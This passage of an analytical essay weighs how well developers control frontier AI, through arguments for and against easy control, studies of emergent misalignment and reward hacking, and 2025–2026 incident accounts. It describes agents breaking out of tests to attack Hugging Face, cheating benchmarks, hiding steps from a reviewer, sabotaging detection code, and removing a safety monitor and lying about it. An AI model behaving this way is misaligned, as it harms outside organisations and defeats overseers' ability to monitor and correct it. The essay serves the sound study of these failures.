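A sceptic about control can accept nearly all these objections and still deny that anyone has full control of frontier AI. The objections show that people can design a system to be checkable, but frontier models are not designed that way. A proof about seL4 follows the structure its programmers gave it, line by line, but a model's weights have no such structure. Developers can surround a model with checkable software, but they want the model to do open-ended work, and much of what could go wrong in that work would come from actions they have to allow.

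It is also unclear what formal verification would prove, because it needs a precise specification and "does no harm" isn't one. Pérez-Acle states that the forbidden operation in his proofs is a specified event, not a model of harm. Alfonseca and colleagues likewise assume in their proof that everyone knows which operation is harmful.

Großmann gives two examples of how difficult it would be to write the missing definition. In the first, an AI system helps a drug company improve the way a protein binds to its target, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later, a new virus appears that uses nearly the same binding, and the same knowledge could now help someone make a weapon. In the second, a model has instructions never to attack software, and somebody asks it to write a secure chat program. It detects a previously unknown flaw in a popular code library and avoids the faulty function.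 The model has not attacked any software, but a clever reader could work out where the flaw is from the way its code avoids that function.

In both examples, the harm depends on facts outside the system, including some that nobody knows yet. The Guaranteed Safe AI research programme responds by adding a mathematical model of the world, so that a verifier can prove a system is safe within that model. Großmann objects that the proof then depends on how accurate the model is. This objection is strong for a chatbot that talks to millions of people, but much weaker for an AI that controls a water pump, because engineers understand quite well how water behaves.

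Gumbau Mezquita grants that a developer may be able to certify one fixed system at one moment, as Melo and colleagues hope. But he argues that if the system can change itself, no general method can determine whether the next version will still be safe. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can remain certified. He also argues that having another AI supervise the first doesn't help, because a supervisor able to judge a general intelligence would itself be one and would need its own supervisor.

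His first point describes a real difficulty, but while developers still decide when a model changes, they can address it by freezing the weights during use, as they normally do, and checking each new version before release. Each version then needs its own guarantee, and nobody has yet produced one for any frontier model. His second point holds only for a supervisor that has to judge everything. For example, a one-line program can supervise refunds, and it has no intelligence that needs supervising.

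The theorems rule out a method that can take any program and always determine, in finite time, whether it will keep to a given limit on its behaviour. They don't rule out full control of a system designed to be checked, as Yampolskiy himself accepts for a program that plays noughts and crosses. They also have no bearing on whether failures can be rare, small and correctable. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident, for all practical purposes, that their phones won't start a nuclear war. They add that it isn't obvious whether the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

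In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky distinguishes two meanings of "impossible". The first is that a mathematical proof from stated axioms shows something can't be done. The second is "I can't see any way to do that", which is how he had always used the word. People have said this of flying machines and nuclear power. A guarantee that a frontier model will never cause harm is impossible in the second sense. Developers don't know how to state the guarantee precisely, and even if they did, they wouldn't know how to prove it for the models they have chosen to build.

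## The argument that AI is easy to control

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think that developers can control AI quite well without a guarantee. In *AI is easy to control*, an essay of November 2023, they put the risk of human extinction from an AI takeover at about 1%. They compare AI with people, not with a perfectly obedient machine, and argue that even superhuman AI will stay much easier to control than humans for the foreseeable future. In other words, they are defending practical control. The argument has five premises:

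1. Developers can read and change every weight in a model.
2. Training by gradient descent alters whatever in the model produces bad behaviour.
3. Developers choose everything the model sees during training.
4. They can repeat an experiment exactly, as often as they like.
5. Human values are simple enough for a model to learn early, before it becomes dangerous.

Belrose and Pope add that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, so that the process could continue "even to very high levels of capability". They wrote when GPT-4 was the leading model and agents could do very little, so later experiments are a fair test of their premises.

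### Controlling a person and controlling a model

Pope sorts the ways of controlling anybody into three groups, and argues that each works better on AI.

| Way of controlling | With people | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Change what they perceive | Offers, threats, arguments, emotional appeals | Developers can try many prompts without the model knowing about the earlier ones |
| Change what they learn | Parenting, schools, propaganda | Developers set the training objective and can test the result in millions of situations |
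| Change their thinking directly | Getting someone drunk to make them more agreeable | Researchers routinely alter a model's internal activity |

An employer can't put electrodes in an employee's brain to make her more devoted to her job, but developers can do the equivalent to a model, which has no right to refuse. Research on controlling AI is also a better investment than research on controlling people. Spending $50 million to perfectly control one person would be a waste of money, but a company could copy a perfectly controlled model as often as it liked.

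Pope granted that people have had thousands of years to learn to control each other, but he thought our control of AI might already have caught up. As evidence, he pointed out that GPT-4 spent nearly all its time working for OpenAI for nothing, which few people would agree to do. This is weak evidence, because a pocket calculator also works for nothing, and GPT-4 had hardly any means of doing anything else.

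Pope thought easy control could also be dangerous. Rulers and employers currently depend on people who may refuse an order. He feared that governments, companies and rich individuals would be able to buy "extremely loyal intelligence" instead, and that a society might never recover from the resulting concentration of power.

Belrose and Pope also deny that jailbreaks count against their view, since a jailbreak is itself a way of controlling a model. Pope compares the contest between developers and users to table tennis, where nobody would say that the ball tends to reverse direction. But this supports only the claim that somebody can control the model, not that the developer can. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that a developer who wants a model never to say anything racist has failed if a user can make it do so with a little effort.

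### Having the weights

The first two premises depend on how gradient descent works. After measuring a model's error on some examples, the software changes every weight by this rule:

new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the error for that weight)

The slope is how fast the error would rise if that weight increased slightly, and η sets the size of the step. Calculating all the slopes takes about as much computation as running the model twice more, even if it has a trillion weights. Someone who couldn't see inside the model would have to change one weight, check whether the model had improved, and repeat this for the next. Parents can't adjust a child's brain even in this way, so they have to rely on rewards, punishments and example.

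Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, objected that having a model's weights is very different from understanding them. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares (2023) also says that researchers who look inside a model will probably notice wasteful or duplicated calculations first, and that fixing these would make models more capable before anyone had learned enough to align them.

Pope replied that Soares had misunderstood the term "white box", which Pope and Belrose use for a system whose insides developers can adjust directly. He wrote that the term has almost nothing to do with interpretability, because gradient descent works even for someone who has no idea how the model functions. This answers the first objection but not the one about order.

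In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, the physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) wants both sides to stop using the terms "white box" and "black box", which different fields use differently. He suggests two facts that everyone could accept instead: explaining a single word of a model's output might take decades, but developers can see and adjust every weight. He thinks neither fact is enough to make someone an optimist or a pessimist.

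Pope's reply addresses whether control requires understanding, and he is right that training often doesn't, but training does require an error to reduce. Gradient descent lets developers influence behaviour that somebody can score, and how well it works depends on how good the scoring is. Marks worried that rewarding answers that look good to human evaluators would teach models to deceive them, for instance by making subtle mistakes that raise the score.

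### Whether training would remove a secret plan

Belrose and Pope argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill you, gradient descent would tend to remove the plan, because the model could use the same circuitry to do its task better. Pope also argues that a model with an unrelated goal has to compute, each time, that behaving well serves that goal for now, which takes more steps than simply behaving well. A shorter series of steps can fit into a network's layers in more ways, so training should be more likely to produce a model that simply behaves well.

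This argument could fail if the plan never affects an answer during training. The slope for the weights behind it is then zero, so the rule for changing weights gives no direct reason to change them. The only remaining pressure is to reuse their capacity, and nobody knows how strong that is in a very large model. Reasoning models also weaken Pope's argument about steps, because they can spread a long calculation over thousands of written words instead of fitting it into one pass through the layers.

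Byrnes pointed out that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that the brain doesn't necessarily erase the desire even though it keeps learning. In a comment on his essay, Belrose asked why anyone would expect the brain's reward system to overwrite every secret desire. Their views are closer than they sound, because Byrnes himself suspects that brains edit desires by a much cruder method than gradient descent. If he is right, the example tells us little about language models. It matters more for the kind of AI he expects next, which would learn more like a brain.

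### Choosing the data and repeating the experiment

Developers control what a model sees, so they should be able to stage a temptation and watch what the model does. Soares doesn't expect this to work for long, because an AI has many ways to tell a real opportunity from a staged one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to be an early case of a model recognizing a staged opportunity. When researchers gave it the chance to blackmail someone, its internal activity contained the word "fictional".

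Byrnes also doubts that controlling a mind's inputs is enough to control its thoughts. Someone lying in bed, taking in nothing new, can still work out something new about string theory. If future AI keeps changing its weights as it thinks, as a brain does, within hours it won't be quite the same system that developers tested.

In reply, Belrose suggested making the learning part of the experiment by letting the AI learn for a while in different environments and seeing how it turns out. A reader added that someone who had studied his mind for a year would still know him well after he had read the morning paper. Byrnes agreed with that example, but thought a better comparison was how a person's values change over years, since companies will want AI that can learn a whole new job.

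Belrose's method should work if the changes are small or quick to reproduce. The method is harder to use if developers want to know what a model will be like after a year of unsupervised work, because they would have to simulate that year of work. For now, companies normally keep the weights fixed during use, so the fourth premise mostly holds.

Byrnes asked Belrose and Pope to say clearly that they would disavow their essay if the most powerful AI turned out to be trained very differently from language models. Belrose refused because she thinks the arguments apply to any system that developers align by directly adjusting its internals.

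### Learning values before becoming dangerous

Nearly everyone in a society understands its values, and children pick them up within a few years. Belrose and Pope conclude from this that values can't be very complex, and that a model will therefore learn them before it learns anything really dangerous. They argue that an AI that learns morality first will want to help people keep it moral as it becomes more powerful.

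Soares called this a very common confusion between an AI figuring out what people want, which nobody disputes, and an AI caring about it. Pope replied that he and Belrose were writing about caring. They claim that a model can easily connect values to its decisions, so one that gradually becomes more capable will be aligned before it can destroy civilisation.

That is a claim about what training tends to produce, and how simple human values are doesn't settle it. Marks gave the example of a model that knows its reward depends on a thumbs-up button, which people pressed during training exactly when they were happy. The model might come to value people's happiness, or it might come to value the button. Both are simple ideas to a model that understands its situation, and they lead to different behavior only when the model finds a way to get the button pressed without making anyone happy.

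Marks wrote this in a comment on Byrnes's essay that listed his agreements and disagreements. He agreed that developers have real advantages over parents, that evolution is a misleading guide to much of the problem, and that models should be able to imitate human moral judgements. He was "very optimistic" about AI that is not much smarter than people. He worried about AI far smarter than any person that behaves well in the laboratory and is then deployed to do work that people can hardly monitor, much of it with other AI systems.

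Belrose and Pope's argument needs the chain of generations to reach that case. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI control at Redwood Research, argued in the same discussion that the chain holds only if each generation is actually aligned. If developers only have enough safeguards to get useful work out of a model without letting it cause a catastrophe, the model might still be waiting for tasks that no human can check. Using it to align its successor would then be a mistake. Marks guessed that this was his biggest disagreement with Belrose and Pope.

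Every link in the chain also has to hold, and small risks add up over generations just as they do over tasks. If each generation has an independent 99% chance of passing on control, control has about a 90% chance of lasting ten generations. To keep the total risk below 1%, each generation's chance has to be about 99.9%. This calculation overstates the risk if people can repair a broken link, as they routinely do with today's models. It is about right for a failure that nobody notices until it is too late.

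### An easy solution that not everyone uses

Byrnes would be pessimistic even if control had an easy technical solution, because somebody may not use it. People want more efficient solar cells, victory in a war or a lot of money, and some will conclude that the best way to get them is to build an AI that badly wants them too. Others may trust a safeguard that doesn't work, want to see what happens, or think it wrong to build minds that exist only to serve. The world would then contain both closely supervised and out-of-control AI, and the outcome would depend on regulation and on whether attack is easier than defence.

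This is a good objection to the 1% figure, which covers the whole world, but not to the claim that a careful developer can control its own model. Competition affects that control only indirectly, by making developers less careful.

### Six thousand pieces of bad code

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published an experiment directly relevant to the second and third premises. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the model supplies code with a security hole and doesn't mention it. The examples contained no opinions about people or AI.

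Afterwards, the researchers asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to code. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis as dinner guests, and suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment". The version that *Nature* published in January 2026 reports rates of up to 50%, depending on the model.

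Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class on security. So the insecure code alone didn't cause the change. Plausibly, the quickest way for the model to get better at secretly harming users was to strengthen something more general, such as a tendency to act like a malicious person. Training changes the weights in whatever way lowers the error, and nothing in that rule limits the change to the subject of the examples.

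This counts against the idea of precise shaping. The researchers chose every example and could measure exactly how well the model had learned them, yet training still produced a broad change that the examples didn't contain. Another of their experiments shows a limit of testing. They trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request, and it gave misaligned answers to other questions only when that phrase appeared. Anyone testing the model without knowing the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

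Yet the result also gives the fifth premise some support. If teaching a model one bad habit brings out many others, its good habits may be connected too, and training on some of them may strengthen the rest. For roughly this reason, Yudkowsky, who is generally pessimistic about AI, called the finding possibly the best AI news of the year so far.

### How far developers could reverse it

In June 2025 researchers at OpenAI found a feature inside a misaligned GPT-4o that they connected with a "toxic persona", and showed that turning it up or down changed how misaligned the model was. Further training on only a few hundred harmless examples made the model behave well again on their tests, as Belrose and Pope would have predicted.

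A November 2025 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic was less reassuring. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used rewards to train it on tasks from the company's real training where such cheats worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such behaviour, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time.

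The researchers then applied ordinary safety training on chatbot-style conversations. The model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped, as did telling the model during training that cheating on the tasks was acceptable. With that permission, it cheated as much as before, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, presumably because cheating with permission is weaker evidence of bad character.

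Developers could therefore correct most of the problem once they knew where to look. The problem was easy to find in both studies because the models gave openly nasty answers or their sabotage was clumsy. A model more capable than its overseers might pass the tests used to confirm the repair, so developers could mistake an incomplete repair for a complete one.

### Agents that repair models

The best recent evidence that developers can correct models is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In this study, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten known faults, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on small models with about two to seven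 billion weights. Each attempt used one chip for half an hour.

The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks for each fault, but not the test questions. The score for one benchmark was the share of the gap to perfection that the training closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks using the geometric mean, which penalizes uneven progress. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps gives 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%, and a model that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall. They also excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

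All ten faults became less common. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For every fault, the top method also helped on a benchmark that the agents had never been told about. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Models trained with these methods also did better than the untrained model in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Variety mattered here too, because the improvement didn't carry over to other benchmarks when the agents worked on only one.

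The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. But the 20% is an average over six people's proposals, and the agents' best method beat the best human one by a much smaller margin. The 28 researchers in the whole study had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. Developers may care more about the cost, which is about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a person.

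Another part of the study comes close to testing the chain of generations. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model, from before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet found a method that needed only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. So a weaker model can correct a stronger one, at least for faults that people already know how to measure. Anthropic didn't test whether such gains last through extensive further reward training on other tasks, the kind of training in which MacDiarmid's model had learned to behave badly.

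The agents weren't fully under control. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. The monitor, like the agents, was Opus 4.8. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

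For AI more capable than its overseers, the main difficulty is work that no benchmark can score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could fail even if the agents aren't sabotaging it. Much of alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check, so people and agents could both miss the same systematic errors and become confident in a model that isn't safe. The agents of August 2026 could use a score to see when they were wrong, but somebody had to know about each fault before building that score. When Anthropic examined its models' cybersecurity incidents, it concluded that its audits before release had not indicated misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour.

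## How well developers controlled their models in 2025 and 2026

Practical control allows some failures, so we can't tell from theory alone whether developers have it. The record of 2025 and 2026 is a better test, and the same four questions apply to each case. Did the developers predict what the model could do? Did it do what they intended? Did they notice when it didn't? Could they stop it and correct it?

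### Predicting what a model can do

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He argues that the best guide to progress in AI is log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it didn't see in training.

A model might give the three tokens in a short test text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. Their product is 0.1, which has a natural logarithm of −2.30. Dividing by three and dropping the minus sign gives a log-perplexity of 0.77. A slightly better model that gives the same tokens 50%, 30% and 85% scores 0.69.

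That difference of about 0.08 is as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's scores have since fallen below 0.8, and its experience with mathematics suggests that a small drop can matter a lot. The company had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for over a year. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports Pachocki's account that when OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread. He expects more new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

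Yudkowsky claims that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score (post quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Researchers disagree about whether such abilities arrive suddenly. Du et al. (2024) tested language models on 12 sets of tasks. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss, a measure of their error in predicting text, fell below a threshold. On others, they improved steadily.

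Nautilus' *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* explains that a team at Stanford attributes many such jumps to how the tests are scored. A model that answers 376 when asked to add 100 and 278 is nearly right, but it gets no credit on a test that accepts only exact answers. If a model gets each of three digits right independently with probability p, it gets the whole sum right with probability p³. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of correct sums rises from about 13% to 73%.

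*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examines a related problem with multiple-choice tests. A model's probability for the right answer may rise smoothly, but its score also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers. If the right answer goes from 30% to 40% while a wrong one goes from 35% to 45%, the model still gets the question wrong.

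The Stanford argument works well for addition but is less reassuring about hacking, where the whole attack has to succeed. If an attack takes ten steps and all must work, a model that manages each step 80% of the time completes 11% of its attacks, while one that manages each step 95% of the time completes 60%. Developers could predict this jump by measuring the steps separately, but they would need to know which steps to measure.

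### A limit based on perplexity

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI better. He suggests one milestone could be a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He expects current methods of auditing alignment to work less well and models to become more aware of being tested.

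The proposal is still vague. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. He also did not say how to measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report relayed by International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

Comparing companies' models by log-perplexity would be difficult. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI's test text is a snapshot of its own code, which outsiders can't use to test other models. The score also depends on how software splits text into tokens. If a model gives a one-token word a probability of 25%, the word's log-perplexity is 1.39. If other software splits the word into two tokens and the model gives each 50%, the average log-perplexity per token is 0.69, although the word's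 probability is still 25%.

Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. One is that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. A more serious one is that writing out a chain of thought greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's graph. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore have missed nearly everything that reasoning models added. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. He still wants other companies to publish their scores, because a trend within one company's models would be informative even if nobody could compare it with another company's.

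Developers are better at judging models that already exist. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as a "High" cybersecurity risk as a precaution. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out the next level, "Critical", for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. It rated Astra "Critical" on 1 September, two days before the release began. Such ratings help a company decide who should get a model, but they come too late to prevent problems during training and testing, which is when OpenAI's worst incident so far began.

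### The update that flattered everyone

The best-known failure of 2025 was much milder. On 25 April OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced their anger and doubts, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy.

OpenAI explained the cause a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The company had added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People often like answers that agree with them, and the new reward weakened an older one that had limited flattery. This is similar to Sam Marks's example of a model that learns to value the thumbs-up button instead of the user's happiness.

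The update had done well in OpenAI's automatic tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. By Sunday 27 April the company had seen enough complaints to recognise the problem. That night it changed the model's written instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

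OpenAI therefore did badly on prediction and intention, and well on correction. It detected the fault in only two days, but largely because hundreds of millions of people could see it. Correction was easy because the company still had the old weights and the model had only talked to people. OpenAI later said that GPT-5, released that August, was substantially less sycophantic.

### How the Hugging Face attack began

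The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was worse on all four questions. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls it the most severe activity of its kind that it has found from its models.

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability, so it ran the test without the safeguards it uses for customers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

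The behaviour had started two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using material from several web links without internet access. The agent kept trying and attempted to break into one of the few services it could reach, an internal store of software packages. On 12 May another agent, which was missing a file, left a note in that store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used the store to reach the internet.

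Training then encouraged some of this. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, as did the more serious cases of agents sharing data without permission.

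ExploitGym gave the agents many reasons to cheat. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of them may have had no solution. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the agents already had the test's hidden answer, which was easy to work out from published code. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the test also checked how an agent found the answer, and they hoped to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

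### What the agents did and what they wrote

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents divided up the work but also got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop.

They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 separate actions, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*. The only customer content they reached was the ExploitGym solutions, which were in five datasets. The damage was small compared with what someone with the same access could have done on purpose.

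The written reasoning that OpenAI published in August shows that at least some of the models recognized they might be acting without authorization, contrary to Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models might not have considered their actions cheating. One agent wrote that it was attacking an outside company and called this "arguably unauthorized". Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't cover them. When a different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the hesitating agent treated the message as permission.

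Other agents refused. One read about the break-in on the message board, called it "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another rejected a proposal to email the owner of a dataset under false pretences. So training had taught some agents to refuse, but the same training failed to stop hundreds of others, and one agent willing to give orders could influence many more.

### Warnings and response

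OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the package store and it went down. The next day staff found that somebody had taken administrator control of it.

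OpenAI rebuilt the store, which wiped the message board, and restarted the tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. OpenAI says the leaders handling the response hadn't understood the significance of the first board. Sabin (2026) concludes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

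The intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents carried out much of it within 13 hours. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day only as a worried customer. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July, 55 days after agents first reached the internet without permission.

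Even after that alert, staff took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the test. In that time agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. Shutting the model down completely took longer. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model, but four days later staff found another version from the same family still running.

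OpenAI could have done much better with tools it already had. It monitored the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents were so open about their plans. But OpenAI had used hindsight to improve the monitors in its investigation, so they may work less well on a new kind of misbehaviour.

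Staff who receive a serious alert should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would have been fast enough against a 13-hour attack if the alert came early and staff followed the rule. The June alert came early, but staff let the test continue.

Most of what outsiders know about these missed warnings comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. METR and Redwood's report is independent evidence about how the agents behaved during the attack, but not about the decisions in May and June or the slow shutdown.

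### Other incidents and the pauses

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic also disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The earliest break-in was in April. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

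OpenAI then paused some reward training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic also stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reward training for several weeks.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had also announced a pause in all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the chatbot incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Either way, the changes OpenAI made after the Hugging Face incident hadn't been enough.

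A few days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI said in October that an agent running on the earlier GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

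| Case | Main cause | Time to detection | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | A new reward that favoured agreement | About two days | New instructions that night, old version restored over the next two days |
| Anthropic's breaches, from April 2026 | Wrongly configured tests | Three to four months from the earliest tests to disclosure | Some tests and training paused for weeks |
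| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Impossible tasks, rewarded cheating, security flaws and missing monitors | Eight days from the intrusion to OpenAI's alert, though staff had seen warning signs since May | Tests stopped, model locked away, training paused |
| Chatbot incident, September 2026 | An agent got past an internet filter | Five days at most | Run stopped, wider pause announced |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model exceeded its authorised scope | Before release | Release shelved |

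Developers detected problems fastest when many users could see the behaviour or somebody was specifically testing for it, and slowest when agents acted where nobody was looking. Companies can fix much of this weakness in monitoring without understanding their models any better.

### Mistakes in the set-up and faults in the model

Some of these failures happened because people configured a system wrongly, for example by leaving a test with a route to the internet or not switching on the monitor. In others, the model pursued something its developers didn't want. One can often tell the two apart by imagining that the developers had fixed only the configuration or only the model's aims.

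Training for the GPT-4o update made the model too eager to please. The system ran as planned, so OpenAI had no set-up mistake to fix.

The breaches by Anthropic's models, by contrast, point more to badly configured tests than to bad aims. If the tests had been set up correctly, the models would have had no real organisation to attack. A model with good aims might still attack a real company if it was told to attack a practice target and mistook the company for it. But configuration wasn't the whole problem, since Anthropic concluded that its audits before release had missed severe misalignment.

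In the Hugging Face case, either better isolation or better alignment would probably have prevented the attack. Better isolation would have kept the agents contained, and better-aligned agents would have reported that a task looked impossible. OpenAI first treated the attack mainly as a security problem. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that by late August the company had concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

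This distinction matters because a company can repair a badly isolated test once, but a model that tends to cheat will bring that tendency to every task. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found signs of such a tendency in GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters turned off, Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures count completed attacks, so the increase could mean that Astra was more inclined to attack, or only that it succeeded more often when it tried.

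The instructions and software around a model can also change how it behaves. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the set-up that its customers get. In preliminary experiments, this could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. A developer can make such a change in an afternoon, so the result supports the optimists' view that people can steer these models. It also means that a model's good behaviour may depend heavily on a set-up that somebody else can leave out.

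### Ordinary use, withheld models and risk ratings

News coverage tends to report incidents and leave out uneventful use. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and outside economists, counted 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025. With that much use, people would notice if the models were uncontrollable in any everyday sense. But most of the messages asked for text, so they are much better evidence about chatbots than about agents with tools, and they are weak evidence about faults that users can't see.

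The withheld releases count in the developers' favour too. OpenAI abandoned a planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because it found a problem with the model. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. These decisions were voluntary, and a company under more pressure might decide differently. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and such signs make a model's good test results weaker evidence.

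Developers also rate the risk that their models will act against them, and the ratings have been low. In October 2025 Anthropic judged the risk that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe to be very low, but not completely negligible. It reached much the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The breaches that began in April 2026 weaken the evidence behind these ratings, which rely partly on audits like the ones that missed the problem. They don't contradict the ratings, because breaking into three organisations isn't a catastrophe and other models were responsible.

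### From tests to deployed models

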